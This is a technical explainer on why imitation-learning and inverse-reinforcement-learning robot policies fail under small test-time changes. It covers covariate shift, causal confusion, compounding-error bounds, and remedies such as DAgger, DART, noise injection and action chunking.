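# Why imitation and inverse reinforcement learning agents fail under small changes at test time, and how to make them robust

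## Learning from demonstrations, and what it means for an imitator to be brittle

Imitation learning trains an agent on recorded examples of someone doing a task. It is a common way to teach robot arms to handle objects, and engineers have used it for self-driving since the 1980s. These agents often do well under the same conditions as the examples but fail when something small changes. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of π0.5, a large robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on a real arm. The policy stacked blocks successfully in eight of ten trials on the original tabletop, but in none of ten on a mirrored tabletop with the same starting layouts. Across four tasks, its success rate fell from 77.5% to 27.5% with the mirrored tabletop.

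Such an agent is brittle, meaning that it performs well in the original setting but much worse after a change that would barely affect a person doing the same task.

### What the learner fits

A robot arm that must lift a cup needs a policy, which is a rule that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a written instruction) into its next motor command. The policy is now almost always a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ denotes the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. A demonstration is a recording of one successful lift. A person steers the arm by remote control while a recorder stores the camera images and the person's actions at each moment. The literature calls this person the expert, even when the task takes no special skill.

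Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict the expert's action. In the notation used here, the loss that Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, give for it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is small when the policy assigns high probability to what the expert did. For continuous motor commands, engineers often use the squared or absolute distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead. π0.5 and several other recent policies learn by a less direct route: the training procedure corrupts a demonstrated action sequence with noise, and the network learns to undo the corruption, so that at run time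 it can start from pure noise and arrive at a plausible motion. π0.5 is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. In all these variants the target is the expert's action. None of the losses has a term for whether the cup left the table.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the purpose of the demonstrations as a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal. It then trains a policy to maximise that reward, usually by trial and error in a simulator. For the arm, a good reward would grow with the height of the cup above the table. Such a reward can still specify the right behaviour when the setting changes, for example when the cup is moved. But many other rewards also fit the demonstrations. A reward for the height of the gripper explains the recordings equally well,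 because the gripper rose with the cup in all of them.

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. A discriminator $D$ receives moments of behaviour, some from the expert's recordings and some from the policy's own attempts, and estimates the probability that a given moment came from the policy. Its output then serves as the policy's reward. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), alternates gradient steps on

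$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D_\psi(o,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log(1-D_\psi(o,a))] + \lambda H(\pi_\theta) \Big\}.$$

The inner minimisation pushes $D$ towards 1 on the policy's behaviour and towards 0 on the expert's. The outer maximisation rewards the policy with $-\log D$, which is large when $D$ is near 0, meaning that the behaviour looks like the expert's. (The last term rewards some randomness, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one motion.) A policy that knocks the cup over receives little reward, because no recording contains a cup on its side. But the discriminator can use any difference between the recordings and the policy's attempts, not only what happens to the cup. If the room was brighter during the recordings, the discriminator can separate the two by brightness alone.

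IRL and adversarial imitation usually require running the policy during training, on a robot or in a simulator. Behavioural cloning needs only recorded demonstrations, which is a large part of its appeal in robotics.

### Two ways of scoring a policy

The cheap way to score a cloned policy is to keep some demonstrations out of training and measure how far its predicted actions lie from the expert's on those. This is the held-out error. The expensive way is to let the policy run the arm and count the lifts. That is closed-loop performance, so called because each action changes the next observation, which in turn determines the next action. If closed-loop failure means disagreement with the expert, as in the analysis by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, the two scores differ in a single subscript:

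$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim d_E}[\ell(\pi(o), \pi_E(o))] \quad\text{against}\quad \mathbb{E}_{o\sim d_\pi}[\ell(\pi(o), \pi_E(o))].$$

Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi_E$, $d_E$ is the distribution of observations when the expert acts, and $d_\pi$ is the distribution when the policy acts.

That subscript matters because the policy's own actions affect the inputs it sees in use. Three seconds into a held-out recording, the gripper is where a competent person moved it, but three seconds into a closed-loop run, it is where the policy moved it, mistakes included. If it has drifted two centimetres to the left of the cup, the camera image may be unlike any in the recordings. A low error on the recordings then guarantees nothing about the next action, which may well make the drift worse. This kind of difference between the inputs in training and the inputs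 in use is called covariate shift. The problem first appeared in ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. Pomerleau noted in *ALVINN* (1989) that training had to include recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested whether held-out error predicts success on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 of the resulting networks on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with the results of 930 trials on the robot. The variant with the lowest held-out error, a version of the Diffusion Policy method, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its rest position.

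Held-out error cannot reveal that failure, because the demonstrator eventually moved in every recording. A policy that fails this way can even score better, because the recordings opened with a short idle stretch in which keeping the arm still is exactly right. When Cowling cut the idle stretches out of the training data, matched policies went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while their held-out scores got slightly worse.

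Some of the ranking across policies is an artefact, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on the next 24 steps and another policy on the next 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. The fair comparison is between π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, which were both scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations their held-out errors were nearly equal (5.11 and 4.98), yet π0.5 succeeded in 73% of trials and SmolVLA in 38%. Almost the whole difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm failed to start; when the arm started, the success rates were 73% and 71%. So held-out error tracks part of the skill, but it doesn't measure how a policy handles situations the expert never got into. These results come from one task on one arm, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere, but the reason for it applies to any recording of competent behaviour.

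An older experiment deliberately produced the same reversal in the Atari game Pong. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained one policy on the plain screen and another on the screen with the previous move printed on it. The second policy had lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played the game.

### Causes, nuisance features and confounders

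The printed move predicted the expert's next move well but did not cause it. Causal graphs make that distinction exact. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first helps determine the second.

Suppose the operator records half of the cup demonstrations in the morning, when the cup usually stands on the left of the table, and half in the afternoon, when it usually stands on the right. Light from a window throws a shadow on the left side in the morning and on the right side in the afternoon. With $T$ for the time of day, $C$ for the cup's position, $S$ for the shadow's position and $A$ for the operator's action, the graph is

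$$T \rightarrow C \rightarrow A, \qquad T \rightarrow S.$$

The cup's position is a cause of the action, since the operator reaches for the cup. The shadow is a nuisance feature, meaning that it doesn't influence the action but may correlate with it. The time of day is a confounder, a common cause of the shadow and the action that makes them correlate.

Now put numbers on it. Let the cup stand on the left in 90% of the morning recordings and 10% of the afternoon ones. Among recordings with the shadow on the left, the operator reached left nine times in ten, so $P(A=\text{left} \mid S=\text{left}) = 0.9$. That is an observation. An intervention would be to set up a lamp and a screen that put the shadow on the left at every hour, written $do(S=\text{left})$. In the graph this deletes the arrow from $T$ to $S$, because the hour no longer decides where the shadow falls. The operator carries on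 reaching for the cup, and

$$P(A=\text{left} \mid do(S=\text{left})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The shadow no longer has any predictive value. If someone moves the cup by hand, its position still predicts the operator's reach, because the operator reaches left whenever the cup is on the left.

A policy that steers by the shadow would be right on nine in ten held-out recordings, since those come from the same mornings and afternoons. If the operator had always put the cup on the left in the morning, the policy would be right on all of them, and no number of further recordings from that room could distinguish the shadow rule from the cup rule. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes a real case. A later ALVINN network, trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, drove well in that direction but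 swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau inspected the network and found that it steered mostly by the ditch.

De Haan and colleagues model any shift in the inputs as an intervention on them. They argue that a robust policy has to predict what the expert would do under intervention, $p(A \mid do(X))$ for inputs $X$, and that only a policy that relies on the true causes of the expert's actions can do that. Their standard example of an input that is not a true cause is a brake light on the dashboard, which comes on because the driver brakes.

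Spencer and colleagues use a textbook criterion that is easy to confuse with this one. An observation $s$ and an action $a$ are unconfounded exactly when $P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is everything the learner observes. In the cup example, the equality fails for the shadow alone but holds for the cup and the shadow together, because once the cup's position is known the shadow adds nothing. An imitator that follows the shadow could therefore be seen as making a causal mistake or as merely having learned badly from limited data, and the two groups disagree about which it is.

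The problem is easier to see when the learner cannot observe the common cause. Suppose the operator knows which cups are full and lifts those slowly, and full cups tend to stand on a coaster. Fullness then influences both the image and the action, but the camera picks up only the coaster, so fullness is a hidden confounder. More recordings of the same kind do not help.

### What can change between training and use

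Small changes differ in what they require of the policy. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether the expert would now act differently, a test that also applies to the cup.

A **nuisance change** doesn't alter the right action. Examples are a new tablecloth or a toy placed beside the cup (an extra object like this is called a distractor). A robust robot makes the same lift and succeeds just as often. The mirrored tabletop was also a nuisance change, because it only added reflections to the image and the blocks stayed where they were. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a more ordinary change, randomising the background, cut a suture-following robot's success rate from 65% to 10% under Diffusion Policy and from 75% to 50% under π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

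Moving the camera also belongs to this class, though it fits less neatly. The cup has not moved, so the arm should trace the same path through the room, but every pixel that carries information about the cup has changed. The policy has to work out where the cup is despite the new viewpoint, which is harder than ignoring a tablecloth. This may partly explain why *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found camera viewpoint among the changes to which VLAs were most sensitive, with success falling from 95% to below 30% under modest perturbations.

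A **task-relevant change** alters the right action. If the cup has moved, a robust policy reaches for the new place, and a policy that carries on as before fails. Success can drop abruptly as the change grows. In a simulated task in Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *WorldFailBench*, a policy succeeded every time with the cup displaced by 20 cm and never at 24 cm. Zhang and colleagues found that pair by deliberately searching for such drops. They moved objects across the scene in steps and kept neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The pair therefore shows how sharp a drop can be, but is little evidence of how common sharp drops are. Some task-relevant changes are not visible to the camera. A heavier cup needs a firmer grip but looks the same, so a policy can at best adjust once the cup begins to slip.

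Whether a policy should ignore a feature depends on the task. In the two-dimensional block-pushing tasks of Toyer and colleagues, colour is irrelevant when the robot must push a block into a corner but essential when it must sort blocks by colour. Training a policy to ignore colour would help with the first task and ruin the second. Toyer and colleagues found in 2020 that standard remedies, such as randomly altering the training images, did make policies insensitive to narrow changes of this kind, but that this was not enough when the new setting called for substantially different behaviour. A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained VLAs new tasks from as little as one demonstration followed by practice. The policies largely kept their robustness to visual and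 language changes, but still had difficulty in settings that required a new way of handling the object.

An **adversarial change** is one that somebody picks because it makes the policy fail. An attacker might try thousands of printed patterns in simulation, find one that sends the gripper past the cup, and stick it on the table. The right action has not changed, so in that respect the sticker is no different from a tablecloth. The difference lies in how it came to be there, and that calls for another measure of success. Against ordinary variation one averages over the changes $\delta$ that are likely to occur. Against an adversary one takes the worst case over a set $\Delta$ of changes the adversary is able to make:

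$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[J(\pi,\delta)] \quad\text{against}\quad \min_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\pi,\delta),$$

where $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the policy's closed-loop success rate under change $\delta$. A policy may lift the cup on 99 tablecloths out of 100 and have a worst case of zero. Robust behaviour here means lifting the cup under every change in $\Delta$, so the choice of $\Delta$ carries much of the weight. An adversary who may take the cup away defeats the expert as well.

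## How a small deviation grows while the policy is running

A cloned policy can fail even in an unchanged environment, because its own actions cause covariate shift. Small errors at each step are enough. If the gripper strays 5 mm from any position where an operator held it, the policy has to extrapolate from the nearest training images, and each resulting error makes the next image less like the training data.

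*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never included Mario standing right against one. The cloned controller often got stuck in that position, and more recordings from the same expert did not help.

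### What one mistake can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ now stand for the number of steps in the task and $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average error on the states the expert visits, $\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, where $\ell$ is 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 if it doesn't (or any loss at least that large). Then

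$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the policy visits only states that the expert would also have reached, so the probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $T\epsilon$. After that mistake, the held-out error no longer guarantees anything, and the total loss over the rest of the run can be as high as $T$.

Take a task of 100 steps and a policy that errs on 1% of the expert's states. The bound is then $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is no information at all, since 100 is the most the task can cost. An exact calculation is more useful. Suppose the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. Step $t$ is lost with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and the expected cost is

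$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t) \approx 37.$$

If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the expected cost is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The held-out error is the same in both cases. The quadratic growth is clearer at a lower error rate. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and no recovery, the expected cost is about 4.9 steps for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for a task of 200. Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the loss grows as $T^2\epsilon$, so no argument can improve the bound without further assumptions.

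One such assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, in any state the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon,$$

but $\epsilon$ is now the error on the states that the *learner* visits, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. When an expert can put a mistake right within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task. When the mistake sends a car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the square comes back.

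The $T^2$ and $T$ bounds define $\epsilon$ differently, so they are not a direct comparison for the same policy. Held-out recordings are enough to estimate the first $\epsilon$, but estimating the second requires knowing what the expert would have done in states the expert never visited. Spencer and colleagues give an intermediate bound. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, a cloned policy with error $\epsilon$ on the *expert's* states loses at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\, T^2\epsilon)$. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes and recovers may therefore provide better data than a flawless one, because showing those recoveries can lower $C$.

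### Labelling the states the learner visits

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, obtains a small error on the learner's states directly. It starts with ordinary cloning. The engineer then runs the cloned policy and records the states it gets into, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of them. These new pairs join the old ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

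$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error that the best single policy in the class could achieve over all the states met during training. If the network is too small to match the expert both on course and while recovering, $\epsilon_N$ stays large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have, so for modern policies it explains the method without strictly covering it.

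Ross and colleagues trained a cloned policy to drive in the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. Adding more laps by the human expert to the training data did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were too similar for the policy to learn how to return to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15.

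*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) points out three drawbacks of DAgger. People find it tedious to correct a robot they aren't steering, the robot has to visit bad and possibly dangerous states while it is still incompetent, and each round requires retraining the policy. On a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the supervisor. Running policies that poor on a physical robot could cause expensive damage.

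### When the length of the task stops mattering

For over a decade the standard reading of these results was that cloning pays a quadratic price and interaction with the expert removes it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent gap came from the analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in the first formula of the previous section. With $n$ demonstrations, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

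$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps does not appear.

The argument compares the policy and the expert over whole runs instead of single steps. The probability that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Covariate shift therefore doesn't increase this probability. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to fitting the distribution of entire runs, which reduces the probability of disagreement at a rate of about $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the runs are.

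This is consistent with the worked example. A policy with an independent 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps, and it loses 37 steps on average if it cannot recover. Foster and colleagues' result concerns how many demonstrations are needed to avoid learning such a policy, and under their conditions longer tasks do not require more.

This result depends on four conditions. The expert's policy must be among the candidates (realisability), and the expert must be deterministic. The total reward must stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer, as it does when the agent earns a single point for lifting a cup. If every step can earn a point, $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly in $T$. Finally, $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with $T$. This is reasonable when one network handles every time step but fails when each step has its own policy, in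 which case DAgger can still do better than cloning. When one network serves all steps and the other conditions hold, no interactive method can improve on the linear rate in general, even if every mistake loses only one step's reward. With a randomised expert, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ when every step earns reward.

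In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with reward normalised for length, Foster and colleagues found that cloning got no worse as the task grew longer. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found that in partially observable tasks, performance depended strongly on task length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. The paper argues that errors compound more because no policy available to the learner could match the expert than because data is scarce. This explanation seems the right way to reconcile the two results. It also suggests that the favourable theorem applies least to robots that act from camera images, because the expert usually knows something the images leave out.

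### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Robot arms raise a further difficulty because their actions are real numbers. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, with such actions, a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that looks well behaved.

Their notion of good behaviour is a strong form of stability. Let the state evolve as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the action. The system is stable if, for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$, any two runs satisfy

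$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the effect of a push at any moment dies away geometrically, both when the machine runs on its own (open-loop stability) and when the expert controls it (closed-loop stability). They also assume that the dynamics $f$ and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and that the demonstrations contain no noise. The learner doesn't know $f$.

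Under these conditions they construct a family of problems in which $n$ demonstrations suffice to learn the expert's actions on the expert's states to within a small error, of order $\epsilon_n$. Yet for any learning algorithm that returns what they call a simple policy, some member of the family gives an execution error of at least

$$C_2\,\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200, until the error reaches the ceiling on the right.

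**How the policy makes the loop unstable.** The core of the proof is a pair of machines with two state variables, $p$ and $q$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With the free parameter of the construction set to 0.4, they are

$$\text{Machine 1:}\quad p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u,\qquad q' = -0.6p + 0.2q + v$$
$$\text{Machine 2:}\quad p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u,\qquad q' = 0.2q + v$$

where a prime marks the next value. With no control at all, both settle to rest. The expert for machine 1 plays $u = -1.4p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0.6p$. The expert for machine 2 plays $u = 0.9p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0$. Either way $p$ goes to zero in one step and $q$ shrinks by a factor of five each step.

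Now let every demonstration of this part of the task start with $p = 0$. Then $p$ stays at zero throughout, and both experts play $u = -0.6q$ and $v = 0$. The recordings from the two machines are identical. A linear policy that fits them has $u = ap - 0.6q$, where nothing in the data determines $a$. Put that policy in control and $p$ evolves as

$$p' = (1.4 + a)\,p \quad\text{on machine 1},\qquad p' = (a - 0.9)\,p \quad\text{on machine 2}.$$

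A deviation in $p$ shrinks on machine 1 only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and on machine 2 only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of $a$ shrinks it on both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes the deviation 1.15 times as large at every step on either machine, so a 1 mm deviation grows to more than a metre in 50 steps.

The instability comes from the imitation. Machine 1 is stable on its own because $q$ pulls $p$ back, through the term $0.6q$. The expert's action cancels that pull, and the expert makes up for it with the term $-1.4p$, which never appears in a recording because $p$ is always zero. The imitator copies the cancellation without the replacement. It could avoid the trouble by not cancelling $q$, but then it no longer imitates the expert, and that is where the ceiling in the theorem comes from. (The full construction has a second region, where the expert's action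 follows a curve that $n$ demonstrations determine only approximately. The small error there is what first pushes $p$ away from zero.)

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system. As training went on, the policies' error on held-out data fell, but they performed worse when run on the system. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because random actions do not disrupt the system's own stability.

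The theorem covers simple policies. A simple policy uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it has is the same in every state. One example is a smooth network trained with squared error, with or without Gaussian noise of fixed size. The theorem applies regardless of how the policy was trained, including by offline reinforcement learning or by IRL that never interacts with the environment.

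Policies outside this class can avoid the error growth in this construction. For example, suppose a one-variable machine follows $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that tosses a coin between $u = \rho x$ and $u = -\rho x$ cancels the deviation exactly half the time, so in nearly every run the deviation soon reaches zero and stays there. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise, can represent this kind of state-dependent randomness. They did better than plain cloning in the simulations, and better still when they executed several actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, and in their theorem for a wider class of smooth random policies, the error still grows faster than one would expect from the held-out error. If the machine is unstable without control and its state space has enough dimensions, the error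 can grow as $2^T\epsilon_n$ for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, whatever kind of policy it uses.

The theorems of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues remain useful when actions are discrete. They require the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when the action is one of four buttons. When the action is a real number, a policy can come within a micrometre of the expert at every step and never match it exactly. The $\epsilon$ in the quadratic bound is then 1, so the bound is still true but gives no useful guarantee.

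Rounding actions into bins restores exact matches but adds a rounding error, which can also compound. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), smooth schemes based on plain binning can keep the rounding error while the policy is running comparable to the error on the recordings, whereas some learned schemes look accurate on the recordings but do much worse while the policy is running.

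The exponential result is for the worst case. Some systems behave that badly, but a given robot may not, and Foster and colleagues saw no dependence on the horizon on a walking robot that also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out enough in every direction. In the example above, a few demonstrations with $p$ away from zero would be enough to determine $a$.

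### Recording recoveries without handing over control

The cheapest way to get such demonstrations is to disturb the expert. In DART, noise perturbs the supervisor's commands during the demonstration, so the robot keeps drifting slightly off course and the supervisor keeps correcting it. The recordings then contain recoveries, although the learner's policy never controls the robot. Laskey and colleagues bound the remaining effect of covariate shift, for a loss between 0 and 1 per step, by

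$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{robot}},\,p_{\text{noisy expert}}\big)},$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the distribution of the robot's runs is from that of the disturbed demonstrations. The best noise therefore resembles the errors the finished policy will make. Since nobody knows those in advance, DART alternates: collect some demonstrations, train a policy, measure how its actions differ from the supervisor's, shape the noise to match, and collect more.

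Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, and the resulting policies performed 62% better on average than policies trained by behavior cloning. On the simulated humanoid, the noise that DART adds to the supervisor's actions reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5%. The analysis assumes that this noise doesn't change how the supervisor chooses actions, and Laskey and colleagues concede that this may not hold for people. DART offers no benefit where the policy can copy the supervisor perfectly and has enough data to do so.

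Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found that plain random noise works without careful shaping. They add noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ to the executed actions in a share of the demonstrations, collect all the data at once, and train on the mixture. If the expert stabilises the system, which may be unstable on its own, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the squared error over a run of $T$ steps is at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared error on the training distribution. Plain noise is enough because it enters through the controls, as the policy's mistakes do, so it pushes the state furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest.

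When noise is added to the expert's actions during demonstrations, the recorder has to store the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot executed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the noisy actions failed badly. Some demonstrations also have to be recorded without noise, because noise shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that more data does not remove. With both measures, collecting the data once matched DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. But noise that is harmless in a simulator may ruin a delicate task, and Zhang and colleagues note that adding it may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

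### Looking less often

Action chunking changes how the policy runs without changing the demonstrations. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes several of them before the policy receives another observation. This can help even though the robot acts without feedback in the meantime. If the machine is stable on its own, a deviation shrinks between observations, and a flawed policy has fewer chances to amplify it. In the two-machine example, a deviation grows because the policy recalculates its action from the current state at every step. If the actions were fixed in advance for long enough, either machine's own stability would shrink the deviation.

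Zhang and colleagues proved that, for machines with open-loop stability, long enough action chunks keep the error of the whole run within a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, regardless of $T$. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. In their simulated tool-hanging task, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer chunks without executing more of each one had much less effect. Robot arms often satisfy the open-loop stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking severely hurt performance there.

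Researchers still disagree about why chunking works. A common explanation is that it shortens the task, since the policy makes fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an older state. Delayed policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, yet they performed about as well as chunked ones, and in theory they reduce compounding errors by the same amount. So making fewer decisions is probably not why chunking helps. Chunked and delayed policies both respond late to a new deviation, which fits the stability account.

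*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested how often real policies meet the stability condition. It inserted small action errors at individual states and tracked them, both while the robot finished its chunk and while the policy replanned. The error clearly shrank at few states, and growth was common among the states that gave a clear reading. The paper concludes that engineers who want a policy to recover from errors should explicitly train it on deviations. Disturbed demonstrations and expert corrections provide such training, but both have drawbacks.

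These remedies all address errors that build up over time, and their guarantees assume that the robot starts from the same distribution of situations at test time as in training. A toy placed beside the cup breaks that assumption before the arm moves. If the toy changes the policy's first action, that error did not come from drift, so practice at recovering from a misplaced gripper on a table without the toy may not help. An engineer could run DAgger with the toy present, but the expert would have to label that scene and each new one. Spencer and colleagues hold that reliance on the wrong inputs is just a form of covariate shift, but even if they are right, a policy that responds to the toy needs a different remedy from one that has drifted.

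## Causal confusion: relying on inputs that only correlate with the expert's actions

A toy beside the cup can change the arm's first action only if the policy has learned to use something other than the cup. De Haan and colleagues called this kind of mistake causal confusion in the first version of their 2019 paper and causal misidentification in the final version. Both versions define it the same way: "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". A policy that relies on a nuisance feature meets this definition only if it fails because of that feature, which happens only when the feature stops correlating with the expert's actions.

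### The brake light

In their thought experiment, two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

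The graph behind the example links two moments in time. Let $X^t$ be everything the learner observes at step $t$, split into separate factors $X^t_1, X^t_2, \dots$, and let $A^t$ be the expert's action. The previous step, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influences every current factor, but only some of those factors influence the action:

$$Z^t \rightarrow X^t_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad X^t_i \rightarrow A^t \ \text{ for the causes only.}$$

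A pedestrian who was on the road a moment ago is usually still there, and a driver who braked a moment ago has switched the light on. So the light and the next braking action go together, although the driver never looks at the light. The cup and the shadow had the same structure, but there the correlation depended on how somebody scheduled the recordings. Here the driver's own last action produces it, and any input that reveals the last action can play the part of the light. (The graph also assumes that the inputs come as separate factors. A camera delivers pixels, so a method that uses the graph first has to extract the factors.)

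Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps. A pedestrian appears 25 times, for 20 steps each time, and the driver brakes at exactly those 500 steps. The light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one step earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from the driver only at the 25 steps when a pedestrian appears and the 25 steps when one has just left. It matches the driver on the other 950 steps, or 95%.

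Now let that policy drive, starting with the brake off. The light is off, so the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off. It never brakes, and it fails to stop for any of the 25 pedestrians. Its error is 5% on the recording and 50% on the road. (If it started with the brake on, it would never release it.)

The difference also shows up in the probabilities. In the recording, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 475/500 = 0.95$. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake for pedestrians, which happens half of the time, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.5$.

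### From the example to a general argument

De Haan and colleagues argue in four steps that a robust policy must rely on the true causes of the expert's actions. Some of these steps are stronger than others.

**Several sets of inputs predict the expert about equally well.** *CIVIL* (2025), which proposes a method for visual imitation, shows this with linear regression. In a one-dimensional version of its example, a robot has to reach for a cup that stands near a bowl. Let $c$ and $b$ be the distances of the cup and the bowl from their usual places, and let the correct action be $u = wc$. If the bowl moved with the cup in every demonstration, then $b = c$, and

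$$u = wc = (w-v)\,c + v\,b$$

for any number $v$. Every choice of $v$ fits the demonstrations perfectly. If somebody later moves the bowl alone by a distance $\delta$, the action is off by $v\delta$, so only $v = 0$ is safe.

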